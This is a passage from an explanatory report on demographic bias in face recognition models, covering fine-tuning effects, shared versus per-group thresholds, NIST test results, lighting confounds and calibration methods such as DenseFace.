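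Bias that survives rebalancing isn't always inherited. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) studied text models that learn to associate single words with answers. In one training set of sentence pairs, 2,368 of the 2,381 examples containing "nobody" had the label "contradiction". Reweighting the examples to weaken thousands of such links reduced the models' bias only somewhat. Strong evidence of bias remained even in models with no pretraining, which could not have inherited it. The reweighting had strengthened links between two-word phrases and labels, giving the models another way to learn the same associations. A face set balanced by race could have a similar flaw if, for example, one race's photographs were mostly taken in dim light.

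### Training on one group after another

A model may be fine-tuned several times, each time on a different group. Churamani, Kara and Gunes (2021), in *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Mitigating Bias in Facial Expression and Action Unit Recognition*, trained networks to recognise seven facial expressions, using about 15,000 photographs from the RAF-DB dataset. In one experiment they trained on Caucasian faces, then African American, then Asian. In another they trained on men, then women.

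They compared plain sequential training with two ways of limiting forgetting. Replay stores some of the earlier photographs and fills half of every training batch with them. Weight protection stores no photographs but penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier groups. A method called elastic weight consolidation minimises

loss = L + ½λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L is the loss on the new group, θᵢ is a weight, and θᵢ* is its value after the earlier training. Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier results depend on that weight, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Another method, synaptic intelligence, uses a similar penalty but estimates importance differently. The table gives accuracy after the final stage.

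| Accuracy (%) | Men | Women | Caucasian | African American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups at once | 70.4 | 74.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| In sequence, unprotected | 59.6 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| In sequence, synaptic intelligence | 71.8 | 72.5 | 76.9 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| In sequence, replay | 72.2 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |

Churamani and colleagues report results after each stage only for the protected networks, which scored 72% to 73% on men before training on women. The unprotected network probably scored about the same at that point, because the first stage has no earlier learning to protect. It finished at 59.6% on men, which suggests that it lost about 13 points. Replay and synaptic intelligence prevented nearly all of this loss.

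By the same reasoning, the unprotected network lost only two or three points on Caucasian faces, from about 77% or 78% to 75.0%. This loss may be so much smaller because the network had less later training. The collection has more photographs of women than of men, but less than a third as many photographs of African American and Asian people combined as of Caucasian people.

Some forgetting was temporary. Training on African American faces lowered the protected networks' accuracy on Caucasian faces by 2.3 to 4.9 points, with the largest drop under replay. Four of the five protected networks regained most of that accuracy after training on Asian faces. The African American set had only about 1,000 photographs, so 25 passes through it may have caused overfitting that training on Asian faces partly undid.

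Accuracy swung more widely in a second task, detecting facial muscle movements in videos. After the third of four stages, accuracy on the earlier groups had fallen by 12 to 15 points on average. Replay did not prevent this drop. After the fourth stage, accuracy was three to five points higher than when the networks first learned those groups. The videos show only 41 people, so these swings may reflect differences between individuals more than differences between races.

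The paper's fairness score is the lowest group accuracy divided by the highest. On race, synaptic intelligence scores 0.996 and replay 0.974, although replay is more accurate for all three groups. Replay scores lower because it does especially well on Asian faces.

Churamani and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the order of the groups. That finding seems to concern the protected networks, and protection may remove order effects that would appear in ordinary fine-tuning.

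Speech experiments from 2025 found similar forgetting, for example in Özyilmaz and colleagues' Arabic dialect models. The same year, Bagat and colleagues used a different remedy, low-rank modules, to limit the losses without storing any earlier recordings.

### Adopted children and late contact

Adoption into a family of another race can change which faces a child sees, much as fine-tuning changes a model's training data. Sangrigoli, Pallier and colleagues (2005), in *Reversibility of the other-race effect in face recognition during childhood*, tested adults of Korean origin whom white European families had adopted between the ages of three and nine. The adoptees recognised white faces better than Asian ones, as French participants did, while a comparison group of Koreans recognised Asian faces better.

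De Heering, de Liedekerke and colleagues (2010), in *The role of experience during childhood in shaping the other-race effect*, found that the other-race effect disappeared but did not reverse in 23 children of Chinese or Vietnamese origin who had joined Belgian families at 2 to 26 months old. At ages 6 to 14, these children recognised 70% of white faces and 67% of Asian faces, a difference that was not statistically significant. White Belgian children scored 73% and 66%. Neither age at adoption nor time spent in Belgium made a measurable difference.

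The two results may not conflict. De Heering and colleagues point out that the earlier study had only 12 people per group, scores all above 92%, and differences between races of at most 2.3 points. Their own three-point difference also favoured white faces, but their harder test produced more variable scores. A larger study might have found a small reversal.

Contact later in life seems to do much less. McKone, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *A critical period for faces*, asked 373 young adults in Australia how much contact they had had with people of their own and another race or ethnicity at different ages. More contact with the other group between the ages of 5 and 12 was associated with a smaller other-race effect, and more contact with their own group with a larger one. All 20 correlations for this period were in the expected direction, and 13 were significant. Contact in adulthood had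 no significant effect. Among Asian students who had moved to the West as adults, those who had been there five years did no better than recent arrivals. The result for ages 12 to 18 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063), so a small benefit in those years remains possible. The study relies on people's memories of their schooldays and did not assign anyone to more or less contact.

The analogy with networks is limited in several ways. A network has no learning period that closes at a certain age. Developers choose the learning rate, and a high enough rate can overwrite anything learned in earlier training. Guy and colleagues propose an experiment on how late a network can still learn to recognize faces of a second race, but its results would depend on such settings. The adopted children in Belgium had at most 26 months of earlier experience, so they are not comparable to a fully trained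 model. Adults who move abroad usually keep seeing people of their own race, which makes their experience closer to mixed training than to fine-tuning on one group.

The kind of experience may also matter. A face network normally learns from photographs labelled with identities. Guy and colleagues cite evidence that merely seeing faces of another age group doesn't help people recognise them, and that people have to practise telling individuals apart. McKone and colleagues, however, found that contact with friends was no more effective than contact with classmates or neighbours. Guy and colleagues also warn that results from networks may not carry over directly to human thinking. The adoption studies make it plausible that later experience can replace an early bias, but they don't show how much data a developer would need to achieve this.

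### Skewed models as known cases

Bias-detection software needs testing on models whose bias is already known. In *InsideBias*, Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020) made such models by training networks to classify faces as male or female. They trained each skewed network on 18,000 photographs, with 90% from one ethnic group and 5% from each of two others, and each balanced network on 6,000 photographs per group. The table shows the balanced networks and two of the three kinds of skewed network, for both designs tested.

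| Network and main training group | East Asian (%) | African and South Asian (%) | European (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, balanced | 94.84 | 95.69 | 95.28 | 95.27 |
| VGG, East Asian | 95.72 | 94.16 | 94.68 | 94.85 |
| VGG, European | 92.46 | 94.63 | 96.71 | 94.60 |
| ResNet, balanced | 95.50 | 95.35 | 96.11 | 95.65 |
| ResNet, East Asian | 96.84 | 94.14 | 94.45 | 95.14 |
| ResNet, European | 94.80 | 95.21 | 97.01 | 95.67 |

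The two network designs differ in which imbalance lowers accuracy more. With VGG, mostly European training data lowered accuracy on East Asian faces by 2.4 points compared with balanced data, while mostly East Asian data lowered accuracy on European faces by 0.6 points. With ResNet, the losses were 0.7 points on East Asian faces and 1.7 on European faces. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, an asymmetry measured in one network design may not hold in another.

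The detector looks at how strongly a network responds to each group. For a given layer, it averages each filter's response over the image and keeps the largest average, λ. The activation ratio is then

Λ = lowest group's λ ÷ highest group's λ

A ratio near 1 means the network responds about equally strongly to all the groups. Serna and colleagues calculated it for the last convolutional layer from only 15 photographs. Every network classified all 15 correctly with near-total confidence, so accuracy could not distinguish the skewed networks from the balanced ones. The ratio was 0.69 to 0.83 for the skewed VGG networks and 0.93 for the balanced one. It was 0.85 to 0.90 for the skewed ResNet networks and 0.99 for the balanced one.

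A cut-off between 0.90 and 0.93 would sort all eight networks correctly, but it would be chosen after seeing the results. Two balanced networks are also far too few to estimate how often the method would wrongly flag a balanced network. The ratio also doesn't reliably identify the group with the lowest accuracy. The VGG network trained mainly on East Asian faces responded most weakly to European faces, but its accuracy was slightly lower on African and South Asian faces.

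The six skewed networks learned their skew in their original training. To test whether a detector can find bias added by fine-tuning, researchers could fine-tune many copies of one pretrained model, some on balanced data and others on data with different degrees of skew. Whoever runs the detector should not know which data each copy was fine-tuned on. Mild skews would be the most informative, because a 90% share is extreme. Networks trained with one group left out, like those in *Frequency Matters*, could be added as known cases.

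### Harm hidden by an average

The ResNet network trained mainly on European faces has almost the same average accuracy as the balanced one, 95.67% against 95.65%, because its gain on European faces offsets its losses on the others. That test had equal numbers from each group. If the groups are uneven, the average can hide a much larger loss. Suppose group A makes up 95% of the test and group B 5%. If fine-tuning raises A's accuracy from 96.0% to 96.8% and lowers B's from 90% to 80%, the average rises from 95.7% to 96.0% even though B's error rate doubles.

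A developer could cause this loss of accuracy for group B by using whatever data was easiest to collect, and someone who wanted to harm the group could cause it on purpose. The accuracy figures would look the same in both cases. Testing each group before and after fine-tuning would reveal the loss, if both tests use the threshold the system will operate at rather than a separate one for each group.

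Both models should be tested on the same pairs of faces, so that only the pairs whose result changes affect the comparison. If 60 of B's 1,000 pairs go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right, B's error rate has risen by four points, with a standard error of about 0.9. The groups also need to be narrow, because a loss confined to older Asian women might barely change the result for Asian faces as a whole.

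A clear loss of accuracy for group B doesn't prove that skewed data caused it, because the training settings can also cause a loss. At Google, Garg and colleagues avoided most of the harm to mainstream speakers just by lowering the learning rate. To separate the two causes, a developer can fine-tune another copy of the pretrained model with identical settings on a balanced set of the same size. If group B loses just as much accuracy, the settings are the more likely cause. If the loss disappears, the mix of data probably caused it.

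## False matches and missed matches in fielded systems

A fielded system usually applies one threshold to everyone, so it can make very different errors in two groups even if its network tells people apart equally well in both.

### One threshold, two kinds of error

Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10. In group A, pairs of different people average 0.10 and same-person pairs average 0.60. Fine-tuning has left group B's scores 0.10 higher, so its averages are 0.20 and 0.70. The best threshold is 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B.

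| Threshold | False matches, A (%) | Missed matches, A (%) | False matches, B (%) | Missed matches, B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's best | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Shared, 0.40 | 0.13 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 0.13 |
| Shared, 0.50 | 0.003 | 15.9 | 0.13 | 2.28 |

At the shared threshold of 0.40, group B has 17 times as many false matches as group A, and group A has 17 times as many missed matches as group B. Yet both groups score 98.8% on a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. Raising the threshold to 0.50 cuts false matches in both groups but increases the ratio between them from 17 to 43, so a ratio measured at one threshold doesn't apply at another.

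Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, found a similar shift in real photographs. They used MORPH, whose pictures resemble police and passport photographs, to test a network trained with the ArcFace objective. Among pairs of medium brightness, the average same-person and different-person scores were 9.9 standard deviations apart for African American men and 8.9 for Caucasian men. By that measure the network distinguished same-person from different-person pairs better for African American men, but at a shared threshold their false match rate was 3.9 times that of Caucasian men.

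### Who bears each error

A phone or border gate compares a person's face with one stored face. A missed match locks out the phone's owner or sends a genuine traveller to an officer. A false match lets a stranger unlock the phone or lets someone travel on another person's passport. In the example, members of A would be locked out more often, and other people in B could more easily unlock a B member's phone.

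A police search compares one photograph with a whole database. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, but a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. Patrick Grother of NIST, quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, says that a missed match when unlocking a phone is an inconvenience that a second attempt usually fixes, while a false match in a database search puts a wrong name on a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

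Searching a database also multiplies the chances of a false match. If each comparison has a false match rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N other people is

1 − (1 − f)^N

At the threshold of 0.50, a search through 1,000 people from the same group would produce at least one false match 3% of the time for A and 74% of the time for B. NIST warns that searches magnify demographic differences when both the database and the people searched for include the affected group. It also warns that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons and need their own tests.

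Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, summarises a test that used 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database. African American women had higher false positive rates, although not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

The threshold matters less when investigators ask for the closest faces. NIST distinguishes investigations after an event from automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare and staff seldom intervene. If the suspect is not in the database, a list of the 20 closest faces contains 20 wrong names, whatever the suspect's group. A shift in scores could still make the wrong matches for suspects in group B look more convincing.

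### Algorithms from different countries

Developers in different countries probably train on different mixes of faces, which gives researchers a natural experiment. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) took entries to a 2006 NIST competition and combined five algorithms from China, Japan and Korea into one and eight from France, Germany and the United States into another. They rescaled each algorithm's scores by subtracting the median and dividing by a measure of spread, then added the rescaled scores within each group.

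The main test compared about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of Caucasian faces, all of people aged 18 to 35. At low false match rates, the combination of East Asian algorithms was more accurate on East Asian faces, and the combination of Western algorithms was more accurate on Caucasian faces. Phillips and colleagues plotted each race separately and compared the algorithms at equal false match rates, so the result reflects differences in how well the algorithms separated people within each race rather than a shift in scores at a shared threshold.

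A second test used only 40 pairs per race, matched for sex and age, and measured accuracy across all thresholds. Both combinations did better on Caucasian faces, but the gap was much larger for the Western one. Phillips and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the East Asian developers may have trained on many faces from both groups, since all the developers had taken part in an earlier competition whose data were 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian. The Caucasian test faces may also have been slightly easier to match.

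In NIST's 2019 report on 189 mostly commercial algorithms, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans, but a number of algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Women also had more false positives than men, though this difference was smaller than the one between races, according to a fuller summary reprinted in Explore AI Ethics (2019).

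The reversal is consistent with an effect of training data, and it rules out the idea that East Asian faces are inherently more prone to false matches whatever the algorithm. Kolla and Savadamuthu's networks, whose training data are known, placed different people from unfamiliar groups closer together, which produces false matches at a shared threshold. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* describes similar evidence from older tests, in which early models that learned their features from training faces showed racial differences, while models with features fixed in advance did not.

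None of this proves that training data caused the differences between countries. Entrants to the 2006 competition supplied finished programs without their training sets, and several were proprietary. Developers in China and the United States may also choose different network designs or tune their software on different kinds of photographs. NIST says its 2019 study does not explore cause and effect. A developer could settle the question for one algorithm by submitting two versions that differ only in the mix of training faces.

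### Current tests

NIST continues to test algorithms that developers submit, and updated its demographic tables in March 2025. To measure false matches, it compares good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at the strict threshold described earlier. It calculates each algorithm's rate for 50 groups, one for every combination of five regions, five age groups and two sexes. The tables give the ratio of the worst rate to the best, and separate ratios for East Africa, East Asia and South Asia relative to Eastern Europe. Because the worst-to-best ratio covers such narrow groups, it should usually exceed a ratio between races alone.

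NIST measures missed matches by comparing medium-quality airport entry photographs with good portraits. It attributes them largely to poor photographs, such as those that underexpose dark skin or are taken with the camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, and NIST names under-representation in the training data as one possible cause.

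These tests evaluate algorithms, not their use by a police force or border agency. The threshold, cameras, database and staff all affect how many people a fielded system wrongly identifies or turns away.

Bultygov and colleagues give current figures by group for four openly available networks. They used one threshold for all groups, set to give a false match rate of 0.1% for Caucasian faces, and compared every possible pair within each RFW group. False match rates were 6.7 to 8.8 times the Caucasian rate for African faces, 4.8 to 7.7 times for Asian faces and 5.4 to 6.0 times for Indian faces.

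Which group has the highest rate depends on the test photographs. On RFW, one network's rate was 8.8 times the Caucasian rate for African faces and 7.7 times for Asian faces. On RB-WebFace, the same network's rate was 3.7 times the Caucasian rate for African faces and 10.0 times for Asian faces. Kolla and Savadamuthu estimate that RFW's African group is almost entirely male, which may account for some of the difference. A developer who tested on only one of these sets before and after fine-tuning could misjudge which group faced the greater risk.

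Öztürk and colleagues found yet another pattern in image-text models that compare photographs in response to a written prompt. Caucasian faces had the highest error rate in five of eight models on IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames. These models are far less accurate than dedicated recognisers, so the result is weak evidence about current border gates or police searches.

### Lighting as a rival explanation

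Cameras and lighting could produce group differences without any skew in the training data. Wu and colleagues measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 MORPH photographs on a scale from 0 to 255. The average was about 139 for African American men, 144 for African American women, 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women.

Skin that is too dark or too bright in a photograph shows less of the variation that distinguishes one face from another. Accuracy was highest at a brightness of roughly 160 to 205. About 60% of photographs of Caucasians fell in that range, compared with 24% of photographs of African American men and 28% of photographs of African American women.

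Wu and colleagues used one threshold for everyone, set so that the false match rate for Caucasian men was 0.01%. The table gives false match rates for the ArcFace network when both photographs in a pair were underexposed, of medium brightness or overexposed. It leaves out combinations with fewer than a million pairs.

| False match rate (%) | Both underexposed | Both medium | Both overexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
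| Caucasian men | not given | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Caucasian women | not given | 0.036 | 0.055 |
| African American men | 0.044 | 0.037 | 0.092 |
| African American women | 0.487 | 0.327 | not given |

Underexposure raised the false match rate for African American women by 49%. But even when both photographs had medium brightness, their rate was 34 times that of Caucasian men.

Selecting medium-brightness pairs does almost nothing to close this gap. African American women have a false match rate of 0.327% across all the published brightness combinations, weighted by number of pairs, which is the same as for medium-brightness pairs alone. The network gives higher similarity scores to two dark photographs but lower scores to a dark one and a bright one, so the effects cancel out. The medium range covers 70% of all the photographs, so closer control of lighting might help more. But when Wu and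 Bowyer later restricted brightness, pose and image quality together, Black women's false match rate barely changed relative to white men's.

A commercial algorithm ranked the groups differently than another algorithm did on the same photographs. At medium brightness, its false match rate was 65% lower for African American men than for Caucasian men, and the rate was highest for Caucasian women. Lighting alone can't explain the different rankings, but differences in training data or design could.

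### Choosing fair test pairs

*Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* tested four algorithms on photographs of East Asian and Caucasian people, who reported their own race. One university took all the photographs under the same conditions, but every algorithm needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces to produce the same false match rate as for Caucasian faces. This is further evidence that lighting isn't the whole cause of the difference.

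How researchers pair faces can hide such differences. If a test pairs a man with a woman, or an East Asian person with a Caucasian one, the algorithm can often reject the match on sex or race alone. Including these easy pairs makes accuracy look better. The four algorithms scored lower when the pairs were limited to people of the same race, and lower still when they also had to be of the same sex. The effect was greater for the two older algorithms. The main test by Phillips and colleagues included pairs of different sexes, so it may have overstated how well the algorithms would tell similar people apart.

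The accuracy gap between races also depends on how hard the image pairs are to match. The two newest algorithms were almost perfect for both races on easy pairs, but all three neural networks were more accurate on Caucasian faces when the pairs were hardest. A fine-tuned model could pass a test on clear portraits and still do much worse on one group in a poorly lit corridor.

The area under the curve summarizes accuracy over all thresholds, but it can mislead about which group a fielded system recognizes more accurately, because most of the area comes from thresholds that a border gate would never use. For the most accurate network, the area was 0.9999 for East Asian faces and 0.9997 for Caucasian faces, yet at very low false match rates the network was more accurate on Caucasian faces.

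### Separate thresholds for each group

If groups' scores differ only by a shift, the obvious fix is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Face Recognition* (Robinson, Livitz and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 800 people, 100 from each of eight groups defined by sex and by the labels Asian, Black, Indian and White. With one threshold for all groups, false match rates differed from the intended rate by up to a factor of two. Separate thresholds brought every group close to the intended rate.

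Robinson and colleagues also report that using a separate threshold for each group increased the share of same-person pairs accepted. At a target false match rate of 1%, the average rose from 52.6% to 53.1%, and the gap between the best and worst groups fell from 1.7 to 1.1 points. But acceptance rose in all eight groups. Changing the thresholds alone should not do this, because a group whose false match rate was above the target needs a stricter threshold, which can't accept more same-person pairs. The evidence that false match rates became more even is therefore stronger than the evidence that acceptance improved.

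A system can apply separate thresholds only if it has a record or an estimate of each person's group. Robinson and colleagues assumed that the ethnicity of one of the two people being compared was known. If the group is wrong, the system applies the wrong threshold, and the method has no obvious rule for someone of mixed ancestry or for a pair from two groups.

### Correcting scores without group labels

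Two methods from 2026 avoid asking for a person's group by using the position of each face among the embeddings. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, train a small model on top of an unchanged face network. Its simplest version calculates

probability of a match = σ(w·m + as + b)

Here s is the similarity score, m is the average of the two embeddings, and σ converts any number into a probability. Training determines the values of w, a and b. Two pairs with the same similarity score can therefore receive different probabilities if they lie in different regions of the embedding space. Another version also measures how crowded each region is.

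The table compares these versions with group thresholds on RFW's difficult pairs. It shows the share of same-person pairs that three networks accepted at an overall false match rate of 0.1%.

| Method | ArcFace (%) | AdaFace (%) | MagFace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.7 | 70.8 | 49.6 |
| Group thresholds | 63.9 | 74.1 | 52.1 |
| Adaptive Calibration, simplest version | 63.7 | 70.7 | 50.4 |
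| Adaptive Calibration, with crowding | 64.9 | 72.4 | 46.6 |

Group thresholds did best for two of the three networks, though they require group labels. They leave the area under the curve within each group unchanged because they move the cutoff without reordering the scores. Adaptive Calibration can reorder the scores. With MagFace, the version that measures crowding raised the area under the curve for Asian faces, the worst-performing group, from 0.942 to 0.960. But it lowered overall acceptance at the strict threshold by three points.

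Some of the gains from calibration may come from compensating for poor image preparation. On LFW, the simplest version raised accuracy from 81.7% to 84.7% with an older set of ArcFace embeddings. When Brown and Russell regenerated the embeddings from aligned faces, accuracy was 98.8% with or without calibration.

DenseFace, the method of Bultygov and colleagues, compares each face with 54,000 reference people, divided equally by race and sex. It finds the 128 nearest, uses them to estimate how crowded the region around the face is, and lowers the match score for faces in crowded regions. The next table gives RFW false match rates as multiples of the Caucasian rate, before and after the correction.

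| Network and training set | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace, Glint360K | 8.8 → 0.9 | 7.7 → 0.4 | 6.0 → 0.6 |
| AdaFace (smaller), WebFace4M | 7.7 → 1.1 | 5.8 → 0.6 | 5.6 → 0.7 |
| AdaFace (larger), WebFace4M | 8.0 → 1.2 | 5.6 → 0.8 | 5.9 → 0.9 |
| AdaFace (larger), WebFace12M | 6.7 → 1.7 | 4.8 → 1.2 | 5.4 → 1.4 |

These large improvements reduced accuracy only slightly. For the last network, with a separate threshold for each group, the share of same-person Asian pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.1% fell from 99.41% to 99.32%. With CosFace, however, the method overcorrected, making the false match rate for Asian faces less than half the rate for Caucasian faces.

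The result also depends heavily on the number of neighbours. With CosFace, using ten neighbours cut the African false match rate to 0.03 times the Caucasian rate, while 1,024 left it at 4.9 times. Bultygov and colleagues chose 128 because it worked well in tests that included RFW, so a developer with different photographs would need to recheck the setting. On RB-WebFace, one network's false match rate for Asian faces was still 2.4 times its Caucasian rate after correction.

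### Large skewed training sets

Bultygov and colleagues question whether developers need racially balanced training data. The standard deviation of RFW accuracy across groups was 0.34 to 0.67 points for four networks trained on large, skewed collections, and 0.49 to 0.94 points for nine networks trained on the smaller, balanced BUPT-Balancedface. By this measure, training on a large, skewed set can produce no more spread between groups than training on a smaller, balanced one.

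The comparison changes if we divide the highest error rate by the lowest, which gives ratios of 2.3 to 4.2 for the networks trained on skewed data and 1.4 to 1.9 for those trained on balanced data. These figures use a separate threshold for each group. At a shared threshold, the skewed-data networks produced about five to nine times as many false matches for the other groups as for Caucasian faces. Bultygov and colleagues give no shared-threshold results for the balanced networks, so their comparison doesn't show which kind of training would make a fielded system fairer.

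### What these repairs cannot restore

Adjusting a group's threshold can correct for a shift in its scores, but not for a loss of separation between its same-person and different-person scores. If fine-tuning on A, in the invented example, left B's different-person average at 0.20 but lowered its same-person average from 0.70 to 0.60, B's lowest possible average error would be 2.28%, compared with 0.62% for A. A threshold of 0.45 would give B the same false match rate as A, 0.62%, but miss 6.7% of B's true matches.

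Methods that use the whole embedding can recover some distinctions that a single similarity score ignores but, as Brown and Russell acknowledge, not those the network no longer encodes. If fine-tuning has made two people's embeddings almost identical, the developer has to retrain the network, ideally on data that include the group whose members it now confuses.

Any correction is also specific to the network and photographs used to set it. Brown and Russell warn that theirs may not transfer to new cameras or a new population. Further fine-tuning changes the embeddings again, so a threshold or correction that equalized false match rates across groups may no longer do so.
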